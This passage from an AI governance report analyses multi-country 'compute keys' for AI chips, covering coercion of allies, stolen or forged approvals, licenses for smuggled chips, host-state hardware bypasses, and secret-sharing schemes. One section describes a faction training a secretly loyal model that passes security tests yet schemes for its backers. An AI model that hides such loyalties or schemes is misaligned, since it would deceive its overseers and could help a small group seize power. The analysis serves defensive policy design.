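Even so, a government might worry more about its lead over a rival. Forethought values a lead because it lets developers slow down at dangerous moments, and suggests that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. An adversary that blocks a run for a month takes a month off that lead. If the allies are three months ahead, they lose a third of their lead and may feel tempted to skip a planned safety pause. If they are only three weeks ahead, the rival overtakes them.

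The lost lead could easily be worth more than the money lost on idle machines, though the two are hard to compare. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of an AI race, the winner reaches a secure, geopolitically dominant position. If a government valued that position at $5 trillion, and a month's delay cut its chance of getting there by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $50 billion, more than 50 times the cost of the idle machines at Abilene. Both the $5 trillion and the one percentage point are invented, and if the government had a two-year lead, a month's delay might make almost no difference.

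### South Korea and missile defense

There is more public evidence for coercion than for the other ways of losing a signature. China has put economic pressure on several of Forethought's nine proposed members, though never over AI chips.

In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced plans to deploy THAAD, an American missile defense system, in South Korea. China wanted the decision reversed, partly because it feared the radar could see into China. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* sorts the resulting pressure by how clearly the Chinese government directed it. The clearest case was Lotte, a conglomerate that had given up land for the missile batteries. By August 2017 Chinese authorities had closed 74 of Lotte's 112 supermarkets in China, mostly citing fire safety. Tourism officials told travel agents, reportedly only by word of mouth, to cancel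 group tours, and the number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell by 48 percent that year.

Lotte lost about $1.8 billion in 2017. Estimates attributed to the Hyundai Research Institute put the wider damage at between $7.5 billion and $15.6 billion, though a researcher there told Asia Times that exact figures were very hard to measure. But China did not restrict the trade whose loss would have hurt both countries most. South Korea's semiconductor exports to China more than doubled in value from 2016 to 2017, and its total exports to China rose by almost 15 percent.

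The South Korean government deployed the system anyway. Stangarone notes in *Why China Lost Its Battle with South Korea Over THAAD* (2017) that public support stayed above 50 percent throughout, and that 72 percent backed the August 2017 decision to temporarily install more of the system. In October the government announced "three noes": no additional THAAD batteries, no part in an American regional missile defense system and no trilateral alliance with the United States and Japan. The pressure then began to ease. In a later review for KEI, a research institute in Washington, Stangarone argues that Seoul conceded nothing of substance, since it already held these positions and no further batteries were available.

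The coercion failed on the usual measure, but there was still a delay, which is all that blocking a training run requires. In June 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, held up four of the system's six launchers for an environmental review, and the military installed them only in September, after further North Korean missile tests. The government said it was following domestic law, which may well be true, but an ally that withheld a signature for three months on similar grounds would delay a ten-week training run by longer than the run itself takes.

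The dispute also shows how hard it is to prove coercion. China denied responsibility and pointed to strong public feeling. Its customs officers held up some Korean goods over errors as small as calling a T-shirt a blouse, and many of the companies admitted to the kinds of mistakes that officials had also penalized before the dispute. Two years later, the Asan Forum still could not establish whether China had excluded Korean car batteries from its subsidies because of THAAD.

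Suspicion continued after the agreement. Stangarone reports that the Chinese press presented the three noes as major concessions, which raised fears of a secret deal. He thinks there was no such deal, but that China gained by sowing uncertainty within the alliance. If a coerced ally had held a compute key, similar hints of a secret deal might have led the other allies to suspend the key.

South Korea had given way to China before, on an issue it cared much less about. In 2000 it restricted imports of Chinese garlic worth $15 million, and China threatened to ban South Korean phones and polyethylene worth $500 million. Within six weeks South Korea agreed to buy almost a year's worth of the garlic, and it secretly promised to lift all its restrictions by 2003. This is worrying for a compute-key system because the missile system protected South Koreans from North Korea, while a license for a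 data center in Texas might seem closer in importance to the garlic restrictions, especially if the adversary asked only for a week's delay.

### Australia after 2020

According to AAP, Australia's national news agency, China began restricting Australian exports in 2020 after Prime Minister Scott Morrison called for an inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic. China's demands went beyond the inquiry. That November, its diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including Australia's laws against foreign interference and its exclusion of Huawei from its 5G network.

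The measures eventually affected barley, wine, coal, beef, timber and live lobsters. Some were formal tariffs, while others, such as the lobster ban, were unofficial. China denied that the measures were related to the political dispute, according to GPS Daily's *China lifts rock lobster ban bringing end to Australian trade barriers*.

Australia kept the policies that China objected to, challenged the barley and wine tariffs at the World Trade Organization, and looked for other buyers. In 2021 it agreed to AUKUS, a new defense partnership with the United States and Britain. China began lifting the barriers after a change of government in Canberra and had removed nearly all of them by the end of 2024. *Effective immediately*, from the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the affected trade at about $20 billion and quotes the foreign minister as saying that Australia had not compromised on what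 mattered to it. That is the government's own assessment, but the main policies did survive more than four years of pressure.

### The Netherlands and Nexperia

China had more success in its dispute with the Netherlands over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple but essential chips in Europe and sends them to China for finishing before selling them to carmakers and other customers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took effective control of the company under a law last used in 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the minister feared the chief executive was improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under an outside trustee.

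From early October, China blocked exports of the finished chips. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, demanded that the Netherlands revoke the order and urge the Nexperia executives to withdraw their court case. Much of the harm fell on other countries. AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reports that carmakers in North America, Japan and South Korea relied on the parts, and that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico.

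The minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called this a show of goodwill. China called the suspension a first step but still demanded full revocation, and repeated that demand in December, according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands to revoke administrative order concerning Nexperia* (2025).

China did not get the court's ruling reversed. Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering with Nexperia's business. By then court-appointed officials were preparing to ask investors about buying a stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

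Whether the pressure caused the suspension is debatable. China had announced exemptions from its export ban on 1 November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, so the suspension came only once the pressure was easing. On another reading, the export ban created the problem that the suspension helped to settle. Both readings are uncomfortable for an ally with a compute key, because the crucial talks took place between Washington and Beijing, and a host state could bargain over an ally's position in the same way.

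The case also suggests that the easiest person to coerce inside a government is an official who can act alone. The minister could suspend the order on his own authority, but he couldn't withdraw the court's ruling, which still stood a year later. A minister who controlled a compute key alone could refuse to sign as easily as this one suspended the order.

### How often economic pressure works

These cases fit the wider research, which finds that economic coercion usually fails. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that economic sanctions succeed 34 percent of the time when governments combine them with other coercive tools, and less than 5 percent of the time when governments use them alone. Sando (2023), in *Data Shows China's Coercive Diplomacy Isn't Working*, reports that a study by the research group Doublethink Lab suggests Chinese pressure does not make countries adopt foreign policies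 that Beijing likes.

The Diplomat's *China's Coercion Is Most Effective Against Poorer Countries* (2023) reviews a set of disputes and finds that China won none of them outright. Its two partial wins were against Mongolia and the Philippines, the only developing economies in the set. Rich countries often sell China things it cannot easily replace, which also helps to explain why China spared South Korean semiconductors. All nine of Forethought's proposed members are rich, and several are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

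A low success rate is less reassuring if the adversary can pick among nine targets. If it pressured all nine and each independently had a 5 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would do so is about 37 percent. One is enough to block a run if approval must be unanimous. If approval requires only six of the nine, blocking a run takes at least four, and the chance of that is about 0.06 percent. It would also reach 37 percent if each target had a 34 percent chance of giving in. The sanctions figures come from many kinds of dispute, so these results show only how strongly the approval rule affects the outcome.

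The research may also understate the danger. It mostly defines success as a change in the target's policy, but an adversary trying to block a run may only need to make an ally hesitate for a few days. It is likely to miss threats that worked in private, because a government that gives in early never faces sanctions. CNAS (2018) warned that China's measures against countries such as Japan and South Korea might have a deterrent effect well beyond their short-term economic damage. RSIS's *China's Use of Economic Punishment* likewise notes that sanctions often fail if judged only by whether they change the target's behavior.

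Timing favors the allies. The pressure on South Korea lasted about 18 months and that on Australia more than four years. Even the two quicker concessions, over garlic and Nexperia, took six or seven weeks. An adversary that waited until a ten-week run started to begin its threats could easily be too late. It would do better to threaten the allies months ahead, but that would give them time to prepare.

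Open pressure can also backfire. South Korean opposition to THAAD fell by eight percentage points between January and July 2017, when China was pressing hardest, and the dispute left China less popular than Japan among South Koreans. Allies who saw another ally threatened might unite and sign more readily. But they would need to agree on how to share the costs, and they have had little practice. Stimson Center's *Economic Coercion from the People's Republic of China* describes a group of American, Japanese and Taiwanese experts who in 2025 were still discussing how to coordinate responses.

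### Saving access for a decisive moment

An adversary with a spy near a key may prefer to do nothing for years. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev analyzed this choice for cyber weapons in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They distinguish a weapon's persistence, the chance that it will still work later if its owner doesn't use it now, from its stealth, the chance that it will still work after its owner uses it.

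A simplified version of their reasoning has only two moments. Let a block today be worth 1 to the adversary, and a block at a later, decisive moment be worth V. With persistence P and stealth S, acting today is worth 1 + S × V in total and waiting is worth P × V. The adversary should therefore act today if

V < 1 ÷ (P − S).

Suppose defenders have a 20 percent chance each year of finding the spy, and the decisive run is two years away, so P is 0.64. Destroying the key would expose the spy, so S is zero, and the adversary should wait if the later run is worth more than about 1.6 times as much as today's. But if the spy only delays a signature, and this looks like ordinary caution, S might be 0.54. The adversary should then act today unless the later run is worth more than ten times as much.

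An adversary would probably save conspicuous sabotage for a very important run, but might use small, deniable delays much earlier. If years passed without a blocked run, the allies would learn little about whether their keys were secure.

### Compute that needs no key

A block matters much less if the host state can train the model on other chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that when restricted chips first appear, almost all of the world's compute would be unrestricted. If half of a project's capacity needed no key, a blocked run could continue at about half speed, and a one-month block would delay it by about two weeks. For at least the first few years, then, blocking might slow training runs without doing serious harm.

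The same spare capacity would let the host state continue training after an honest refusal, which foreign keys are supposed to prevent. Forethought's proposal would require members to ban all frontier training outside the project. If they obeyed the ban, an adversary who blocked the project would stop all of the members' frontier training.

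## Helping to authorize an illegitimate training run

Under a six-of-nine rule, one compromised ally can't start a training run alone, because it can supply only one of the six signatures needed. Its value to an adversary depends on how the adversary would get the other five. A faction inside the host state might want the ally's signature because it has the chips, and perhaps the host's own compute key, but lacks some of the foreign signatures. A foreign adversary might want the signature to help license chips it has smuggled into a hidden data center, since the chips will stop working without a license.

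### What a faction would want to train

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, all of whom are close to the chips in a country with the largest data centers.

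Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A faction would therefore want AI systems that could replace those people and were loyal only to its leader. If open loyalty would cause alarm, a model could be secretly loyal. It would appear to serve the army or ministry that used it and pass its security tests, but would act for the faction when it tried to seize power. The faction would also want exclusive access to the strongest model, in a version without the safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests.

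The faction needs signatures only until training ends. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the faction could move the finished weights to a smaller number of chips that need no license. Allies who discovered in the ninth week of a ten-week run that it was illegitimate could still stop it by refusing the next license, but a refusal two weeks later would achieve little because training would already be finished.

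### Why a foreign adversary might help

The faction might not need foreign help to compromise an ally. If it included the head of state, it could order the host's intelligence services, which may know the allies' systems well, to target allied keys. But such an order would involve many people, any of whom might expose it. A foreign power with a spy already near an ally's key could offer that ally's signature with far less risk of exposure inside the host state.

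Governments have helped factions in rival countries before. In April 1917, while at war with Russia, Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train from exile in Switzerland, hoping he would weaken the Russian government. The Bolsheviks took power that November and made peace with Germany the following March. An adversary might similarly hope that a power struggle would distract the host state or break up its alliances.

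The adversary might also want leverage over the faction, which it could blackmail with proof that the faction had used a stolen signature. Or it might ask for a say in the training. Forethought notes that foreign adversaries could insert secret loyalties, in which case the faction would be training a model that served someone else.

The adversary has a strong reason to refuse. Forethought warns that the leaders of a successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI could go on to control much of the rest of the world. An adversary that supplied the missing signature might be among the first to suffer. It would probably take that risk only if it expected to control the model, or if it thought the faction would succeed anyway. A safer course would be to supply the signature and then expose the plot, which could destroy the allies' trust in one another without giving the faction its model.

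### Licenses for smuggled chips

Petrie designed the chip off-switch mainly to stop a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar case, in which a state lets some of its chips "go missing" and sends them to a secret data center. The state can plausibly deny this as long as some chips really do get lost. If missing chips were refused licenses, the state could not use them without stolen signatures, so it would have a direct reason to steal them.

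If six of the nine keyholders must sign, it is worse off than the faction, because it doesn't start with the host's signature. With the chances of compromise assumed earlier (2 percent a year for eight keyholders and 20 percent for the weak one), it would get six signatures about once in 28 million years. But under Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that any one major state could license a chip, one compromised keyholder would be enough.

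The adversary would also need the signatures for much longer than a faction would. A faction's ten-week run would take about two dozen rounds of three-day licenses, while a secret data center would need about 120 rounds a year for as long as it operated. A bribed custodian would have trouble hiding that many improper signatures. A copied key would be much more useful, since the adversary could sign in private.

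An attacker can also get licenses for smuggled chips without compromising any key. In Petrie's main design, each chip requests a license by sending out random numbers that do not reveal its location. An accomplice who helped collect these numbers for a legitimate run on 16,000 chips could add those of 160 smuggled chips, making the batch only 1 percent larger. Honest keyholders would then license the smuggled chips along with the rest.

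One of Petrie's alternative designs would make this harder. It replaces the random number with a permanent identity number for each security block, followed by a count of the licenses used so far. Keyholders could compare the identity numbers with a list of missing chips. A smuggled chip could not use another chip's identity numbers, because its own security blocks would reject the resulting license.

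### When the vote is close

Suppose the faction controls the host's compute key and needs five of the eight foreign signatures. If all five must come from compromised keys, its chance of getting them in a given year is about one in a million. This assumes that the weak ally is one of the eight, that the compromises are independent, and that whoever controls the compromised keys will use them for the faction.

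The chance rises steeply if some allies sign willingly. If four do, the faction needs only one signature from the other four. If the weak ally is among those four, the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.80, or about 25 percent. If the weak ally has already signed, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent, because the other four are all strong.

| Foreign allies that sign willingly | Signatures still needed | Chance if the weak ally holds out | Chance if the weak ally has signed |
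|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 8 | 0.0001% | – |
| 1 | 4 of 7 | 0.003% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.08% | 0.015% |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 8% |

The weakest ally therefore matters most when the vote is close. With four willing signers, its reluctance adds about 17 percentage points to the faction's chance, compared with a little over one point with three. Its relative effect is larger further up the table. If only one ally signs willingly, it multiplies the chance by about six, but the risk remains negligible.

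A common-cause failure with a 1 percent chance of compromising every ally at once would add about one percentage point to each figure. That increase would be much larger than the original figures in the first three rows but small relative to the figure in the last.

A faction that understood these odds would try to persuade the secure allies and save its spies for the weakest one. It could also make its request when the allies were divided, because one corrupt signature could then tip the decision, which it could not do if almost all of them were opposed. Ordinary political disagreements could divide them without any plot. Coercion would increase the risk, since a reluctant ally that nobody has infiltrated may still give in to threats. The host state might be well placed to make such threats, because many of its allies depend on it for defense.

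### Signing a false description

An honest government acting freely would sign an illegitimate run only by mistake. Signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit made such a mistake when altered software showed them the wrong transaction. With compute keys, signers could make one even if the software worked perfectly, because the host's description of the job could be false.

The simplest lie would be to describe one job and run another. The guarantee processor, a proposed second chip that monitors an AI chip's work, could make this difficult by requiring signatures for one specific run. It would be much less useful against an accurate but incomplete description. The host could train the model it had described, and the faction could then alter it.

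Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model's behavior, typically uses less than 1 percent of the computing of the original training. If the chips required foreign signatures only for very large runs, the faction might not need a signature to fine-tune the model. The keyholders could carefully check the main run, approve it for good reasons, and still help to produce a secretly loyal model.

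*AI Integrity* (2026), which examines hidden loyalties and how attackers might insert them, gives some reason to expect the tampering to come late in training. It says it is unclear whether attackers can create sophisticated loyalties by planting material in the data for the first stage of training, because the changes in behavior may be too precise for such an indirect method. It argues that the most severe long-term threat is models that scheme for an attacker without a trigger, because scheming is hard to detect. Its assessment in June 2026 was that models could not yet do this but might soon.

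Requiring more signatures is a weak defense against deception if the keyholders do not talk to each other. Suppose each of the eight foreign keyholders has a 20 percent chance of recognizing a false description. If they judge independently and keep their doubts to themselves, the chance that at least five are fooled is about 94 percent. If anyone who notices the deception can convince the others, it works only if all eight miss it, which has a 17 percent chance. If each keyholder instead has a 50 percent chance of noticing, these chances fall to 36 percent and 0.4 percent.

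But these keyholders probably wouldn't judge independently, since they would all read much the same file from the host. If they all noticed the lie or all missed it, and the chance of noticing was 20 percent, the host would have an 80 percent chance of success however many signatures the chips required. A keyholder with better experts might still catch the lie, but the others would have to decide whether its warning was honest.

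The ally easiest to deceive may not be the easiest to infiltrate. A small government could guard its key very well and still have nobody who can tell whether a training plan makes sense.

### How much to tell the keyholders

The obvious remedy is to tell keyholders more about each run. According to Forethought, an auditor looking for secret loyalties would ideally see, among other things, the inside of the model, the training data, the training code, the code that generated the data, and a detailed history of how developers changed that code. Someone who sees all this has a much better chance of noticing the unusual techniques that inserting a loyalty may require.

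*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give inspectors much of this access. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site for any training run above a certain size and would have to approve it in writing before it started. They would check that the training code used only techniques on an approved list. Either side could withhold approval or demand changes.

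But an inspector who can read the code can also pass it on. According to Sastry and colleagues, leading AI companies increasingly withhold details of how they train their models, even the amount of computing they use, and may restrict the most sensitive facts to a few employees. A rival could learn from a leak how much it would have to invest to match a model, and from the code how to do so, perhaps with less computing.

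The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had both a foreign veto and a leak through an ally. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Forethought suggests as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the project with the British mission, had given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Excluding the British would not have kept the secret, because Americans on the project also spied for the Soviets. But Fuchs was among the most damaging spies, and he got his access through the partnership.

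The more keyholders know about a training run, the harder they are to deceive, but the more they can leak. Secrecy tends to protect the host state from foreign rivals, but it also tends to help a faction inside that state deceive the allies. The faction could truthfully cite the allies' past leaks as a reason to tell them almost nothing. The allies would have trouble distinguishing this excuse from a responsible government's caution.

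The best balance depends partly on how long the secrets last. If rivals would discover a training technique within a few months anyway, leaking it would do little harm compared with an illegitimate run. The host has a stronger case for withholding a technique that would give it a lead of several years.

### Proofs that reveal only selected facts

The zero-knowledge proofs suggested by Sastry and colleagues might ease this dilemma by letting keyholders check claims about a run without seeing its code or data. In the most private version, a regulator would receive only a yes or no on whether the computation followed the rules. Arms inspectors have developed "information barriers" that similarly let them confirm facts about a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

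Proving everything that happened during a large training run is still far too expensive. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each step of training for a fairly small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving facts about the finished model instead. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

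1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how accurately the model predicts text or how it scores on a safety test.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the weights but prevents the developer from changing them.
3. The auditor chooses the test material. The developer can no longer adjust the model to suit it.
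4. The developer runs the test and proves that the committed model really got the reported score.

For the parts of the calculation the prototype covers, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are for short test material, and frontier models are much larger than the models tested.

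The method has a timing problem for compute keys, since the keyholders must sign before a finished model exists. Expiring licenses would partly solve this, because keyholders could demand a proof about the latest saved version of the model before renewing a license. This would show them how the model was developing, but they would still have to approve the start of the run without a proof.

A good score would not show what the model is for, either. A secretly loyal model could pass every test an auditor thought of, and the proof of its score would still be valid. The developer could also commit to a harmless model while training another one. To rule that out, keyholders would have to account for everything else the chips had done.

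*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check declared and undeclared uses of AI chips while keeping the details confidential. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that secure chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters could eventually do this, but they expect that states could get around all three until research makes substantial progress. Even if a check confirmed that a run followed a technical rule, the rule might not address the real danger.

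Baker and colleagues find that whistleblower programs are much closer to being ready. These programs also help when a run's purpose is hidden, because staff may know what the run is for even if the chips can't show it. How well the programs work depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal they are. This is a serious limitation if Forethought is right that AI could replace most of the people who develop AI, because a faction that needed only a handful of people would have few potential whistleblowers.

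### A host state that bypasses the keys

All this assumes that the chips won't run without the required signatures. The most serious objection to foreign compute keys is that the host state might get around this requirement. It has the chips in its own territory, can send soldiers to the data centers, and may have jurisdiction over the companies that designed the hardware. If it can make the chips work without signatures, the allies' keys offer no protection, and an adversary does not need to compromise an ally.

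The security blocks in Petrie's design are meant to make a physical attack very slow, because an attacker would have to disable most of them. The tools engineers commonly use to edit a chip's circuits are also too coarse for the smallest features of an advanced chip.

As a rough estimate, if each of 16,000 chips has 1,000 blocks and disabling half the blocks on each chip is enough, the attacker needs to make eight million edits. At an hour per edit, 100 machines running continuously would need about nine years. The hour and the number of machines are invented, but the total would remain large under assumptions much more favorable to the attacker. Ansari likewise concludes that a state with specialist laboratories could open and alter individual chips, but that such attacks do not scale to thousands.

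Ansari considers the more serious threat from states to be a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would reach every chip in a production run. The host might have arranged such a backdoor years earlier as insurance against its allies, and a faction that took control of the government would inherit it.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking detailed images of about one in every thousand finished chips and comparing them with the approved design. If somebody had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 16,000 were altered, it would almost certainly include one. But this check would miss a backdoor in the approved design, because every chip would match. They also propose having designers from mutually suspicious countries justify each design choice to one another, which should make a hidden weakness much harder to include.

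They do not expect the first protective enclosures to withstand an attacker with unrestricted access, and would have inspectors check random chips for damage. Ansari compares this with nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. Such evidence works well against a government that fears the consequences, but less well against a faction that expects to hold power before anyone can respond.

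The keys would probably delay a determined host state but not stop it forever. A delay of several months could still be valuable, because a physical bypass would require engineers, equipment and access to thousands of chips, and people might notice and object. The host would not need a bypass if it had enough chips without locks.

The chance of a bypass also affects how much the weakest ally matters. Suppose the host has a 10 percent chance of bypassing the keys, independently of what happens to the allies. If the faction needs five foreign signatures, its overall chance of running the job is 10 percent, and better security among the allies would barely reduce it. If it needs only one, the chance is 32 percent when the weak ally has not signed and 17 percent when it already has.

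### When a stolen approval is still worth having

Even a faction that could bypass the keys might prefer valid signatures, because they would work immediately, while a bypass might take months. Valid signatures would also leave the chips undamaged, so an inspector would later find nothing wrong with the hardware.

The main advantage may be that the run would look lawful. Thousands of people help to build, power and operate a large data center, and many of them would refuse to work on a run that the allies had rejected, or at least question it. If the system showed six valid signatures, they would have much less reason to suspect anything, and a worried employee would find it harder to persuade a journalist or a judge that something was wrong. According to Forethought, coups often succeed by discouraging resistance through the impression that their success is inevitable. Apparent approval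 from foreign governments could contribute to that impression.

An ally that discovered its signature on a run it had never approved could say so publicly, but the signature would pass every technical test. The faction could reply that the ally had changed its mind, or that one part of its government did not know what another had signed. Even if the argument lasted only a few weeks, a ten-week run could finish in that time.

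An adversary with smuggled chips gains little from the appearance of legality, because it wants nobody to know that the chips are running. A stolen authorizing set would let it use all the chips as they are, saving the expense of defeating thousands of circuits in each. A faction that openly controlled the state and had plenty of chips that need no license would gain least from a stolen approval, and it might no longer care whether the run looked lawful.

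## Key arrangements that tolerate a compromised ally

Allies can arrange the keys so that an adversary gains little from one compromised government. This works only if the chips obey the keys, since a host state that can bypass them doesn't need to compromise anyone. Few arrangements help against both blocking and forgery, and several protect against one by making the other easier. Most of the figures below use the earlier example, in which any six of nine allies can approve a run. Eight of the allies each have a 2 percent chance of being compromised per year, and the ninth has a 20 percent chance.

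### Sharing one key among the allies

In the arrangements so far, each ally has its own compute key and the chips count signatures. The allies could instead hold shares of a single key. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it easily, while k − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely.

Padlocks could do the same job, but a safe that any six of nine allies could open, and no fewer, would need 126 locks, and each ally would carry 56 keys. Shamir's scheme replaces the locks with arithmetic. In this simplified version, any two of three allies can recover a secret number from 0 to 10. The arithmetic wraps around after 10, so 11 counts as 0 and 12 as 1.

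1. The secret is 4. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 5, and uses the formula 4 + 5x.
2. Ally 1 gets the value at x = 1, which is 9. Ally 2 gets 14, which wraps to 3. Ally 3 gets 19, which wraps to 8.
3. Allies 1 and 2 compare shares. From 9 to 3 is a step of −6, which wraps to 5. Going back one step from 9 gives the secret, 4.

Ally 1 has only the number 9. Any secret from 0 to 10 could have produced that share, each with a different random number, so Ally 1 learns nothing about the secret from it. A six-of-nine version works the same way but uses a formula with five random numbers. A real key would be a number about 77 digits long.

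Secret sharing doesn't change the risk figures, because an adversary still has to compromise six allies to forge an approval and four to block one. It does let the chips store one public key and check one signature instead of six. The main danger comes when the key is used, because in the original scheme someone has to combine the shares on one computer, and whoever controls that computer gets the whole key. Newer threshold-signature methods avoid this by having each ally compute part of the signature from its own share.

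### Refreshing the shares

A thief who steals one share a year could eventually collect enough to reconstruct the secret. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a way to renew the shares periodically without changing the secret, so that a share stolen in one period is useless in the next.

In the toy example, the allies could add the values of a second formula, 7x, to their shares. Because 7x is zero at x = 0, the secret stays the same, but the shares change from 9, 3 and 8 to 5, 6 and 7. A thief who stole Ally 1's old share and then Ally 2's new one would combine 9 with 6 and get 1, which is not the secret.

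Refreshing the shares suits compute keys because it leaves the public key unchanged, and Petrie's main design builds that key permanently into each chip. The allies can therefore refresh their shares every month without touching the chips.

Refreshing the shares could greatly reduce the risk of forgery. If stolen shares accumulate for ten years, the chance that somebody can forge an approval reaches about 0.6 percent. Refreshing every year lowers that ten-year chance to about 0.000035 percent, provided that each thief had only a copy and no continuing access. It doesn't protect against a corrupt custodian, who would receive the new share. Refreshing helps against blocking mainly when shares are damaged or lost, because the scheme of Herzberg and colleagues lets the other holders restore them.

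The allies must also destroy their old shares, including any in backups, and they can't easily check that everyone has done so. The refresh procedure itself can have flaws. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing schemes and proposed modified versions to resist them.

### Splitting a key inside each country

An ally could divide its own key among, for example, its defense ministry, its technology regulator and a court, and require two of the three to sign. If each institution has an independent chance p of compromise, the chance that an adversary controls at least two is 3p² − 2p³. This is about 0.12 percent for an ally whose institutions each have a 2 percent chance of compromise, and about 10 percent for the weak ally, whose institutions each have a 20 percent chance.

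When any two of a country's three institutions can sign for it, one compromised institution can neither forge the country's signature nor withhold it. If all nine allies split their keys this way, the yearly chance of a block would fall from 32 to 11 percent under unanimity, and from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 100 million under six of nine. Requiring all three institutions to sign would make forgery still harder, but then any one of them could withhold the country's signature.

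But one country's institutions are unlikely to be independent. The same security office may vet all their custodians, and an official like Herman Simm could then reach all three. If a strong ally also has a 1 percent yearly chance of a spy with such reach, its total risk is 1.1 percent, so splitting the key cuts the original 2 percent risk by a little under half. A split also helps less against coercion if the head of government can give orders to all three institutions. A court or another body that ministers can't instruct is therefore more useful than a third ministry.

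The chips would have to count the approving countries as well as the approving institutions. If they accepted any 12 of the 27 institutions, four governments that controlled all their own institutions could approve a run. Under the nested rule, the smallest group that can authorize a run also has 12 institutions, but these must include two in each of six countries. The smallest group that can block a run has eight. Nikov and colleagues extend share refreshing to more complicated rules like this one.

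### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The root key of the domain name system is a well-documented example of divided custody in practice. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers from 13 countries, seven for each of two sites in the United States. Seven more people hold recovery shares, including one in China and two in the United States. Another 12 people are on standby as replacements.

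According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the three officers needed to activate a site's hardware each bring a key that opens a deposit box containing the credentials for the hardware. They don't hold the root key. Five of the seven recovery holders can reconstruct the master key that protects the backups.

Operators also plan for absence and loss. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes inviting at least four officers in case one can't do the job, and the key management policy requires each recovery holder to prove annually that they still have their share. A similar check could reveal a lost compute key before the allies needed it. If couriers lose track of a device carrying a newly made key, even briefly, IANA requires the operator to treat the key as compromised and never use it.

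Openness provides part of the security. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the community representatives, describes hardware that never connects to a network and outside witnesses who watch each signing ceremony and vouch for it. Allied governments could similarly witness each other's signings.

This arrangement differs from one between rival governments in several ways. The officers are private individuals who confirm a routine procedure, so they rarely have a political reason to refuse. One organization runs both sites, and in an emergency its staff can open the deposit boxes without the officers, which no government would accept for its own key. In 2008 the US government considered an arrangement closer to one for compute keys. Under *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, two or more separate organizations would each have held a share of the root key.

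IANA also publishes the officers' names. Governments would probably keep the names of compute-key custodians secret, because an adversary who had them would know whom to bribe or threaten.

Keyholders would also have to sign far more often than root-key officers do. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows about four ceremonies a year, each signing enough for three months, while three-day licenses would need about 120 rounds a year. Root-key officers can sign ahead because they know what the later signatures will cover, but chips in Petrie's main design generate a new random number for each license, and the keyholders have nothing to sign until the chip generates it.

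Petrie's variant with identity numbers and license counts would let allies sign licenses in advance, because the next number is predictable. They could lock away several months of signed licenses for emergencies. This would protect a run against a block, but anyone who stole these licenses could keep the chips running after the allies had changed their minds.

### Starting, continuing and stopping a run

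The allies can use different approval rules for different decisions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that large changes to the chips' rules might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. The same idea could apply to training runs.

If starting a run takes seven of nine signatures and each renewal takes five, the yearly chance that an adversary can block the start is 0.24 percent, and the chance that it can block a renewal is 0.0002 percent. Most of the blocking risk then falls before the run begins, when the chips can still do other work. Requiring seven signatures also makes a forged start extremely unlikely.

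A lower renewal threshold makes it harder for allies to stop a run after they discover that somebody has deceived them. Under a five-of-nine rule, five allies must refuse renewal to stop the run, compared with three under a seven-of-nine rule. A group that mainly fears an illegitimate run should therefore set a high threshold and accept more interruptions.

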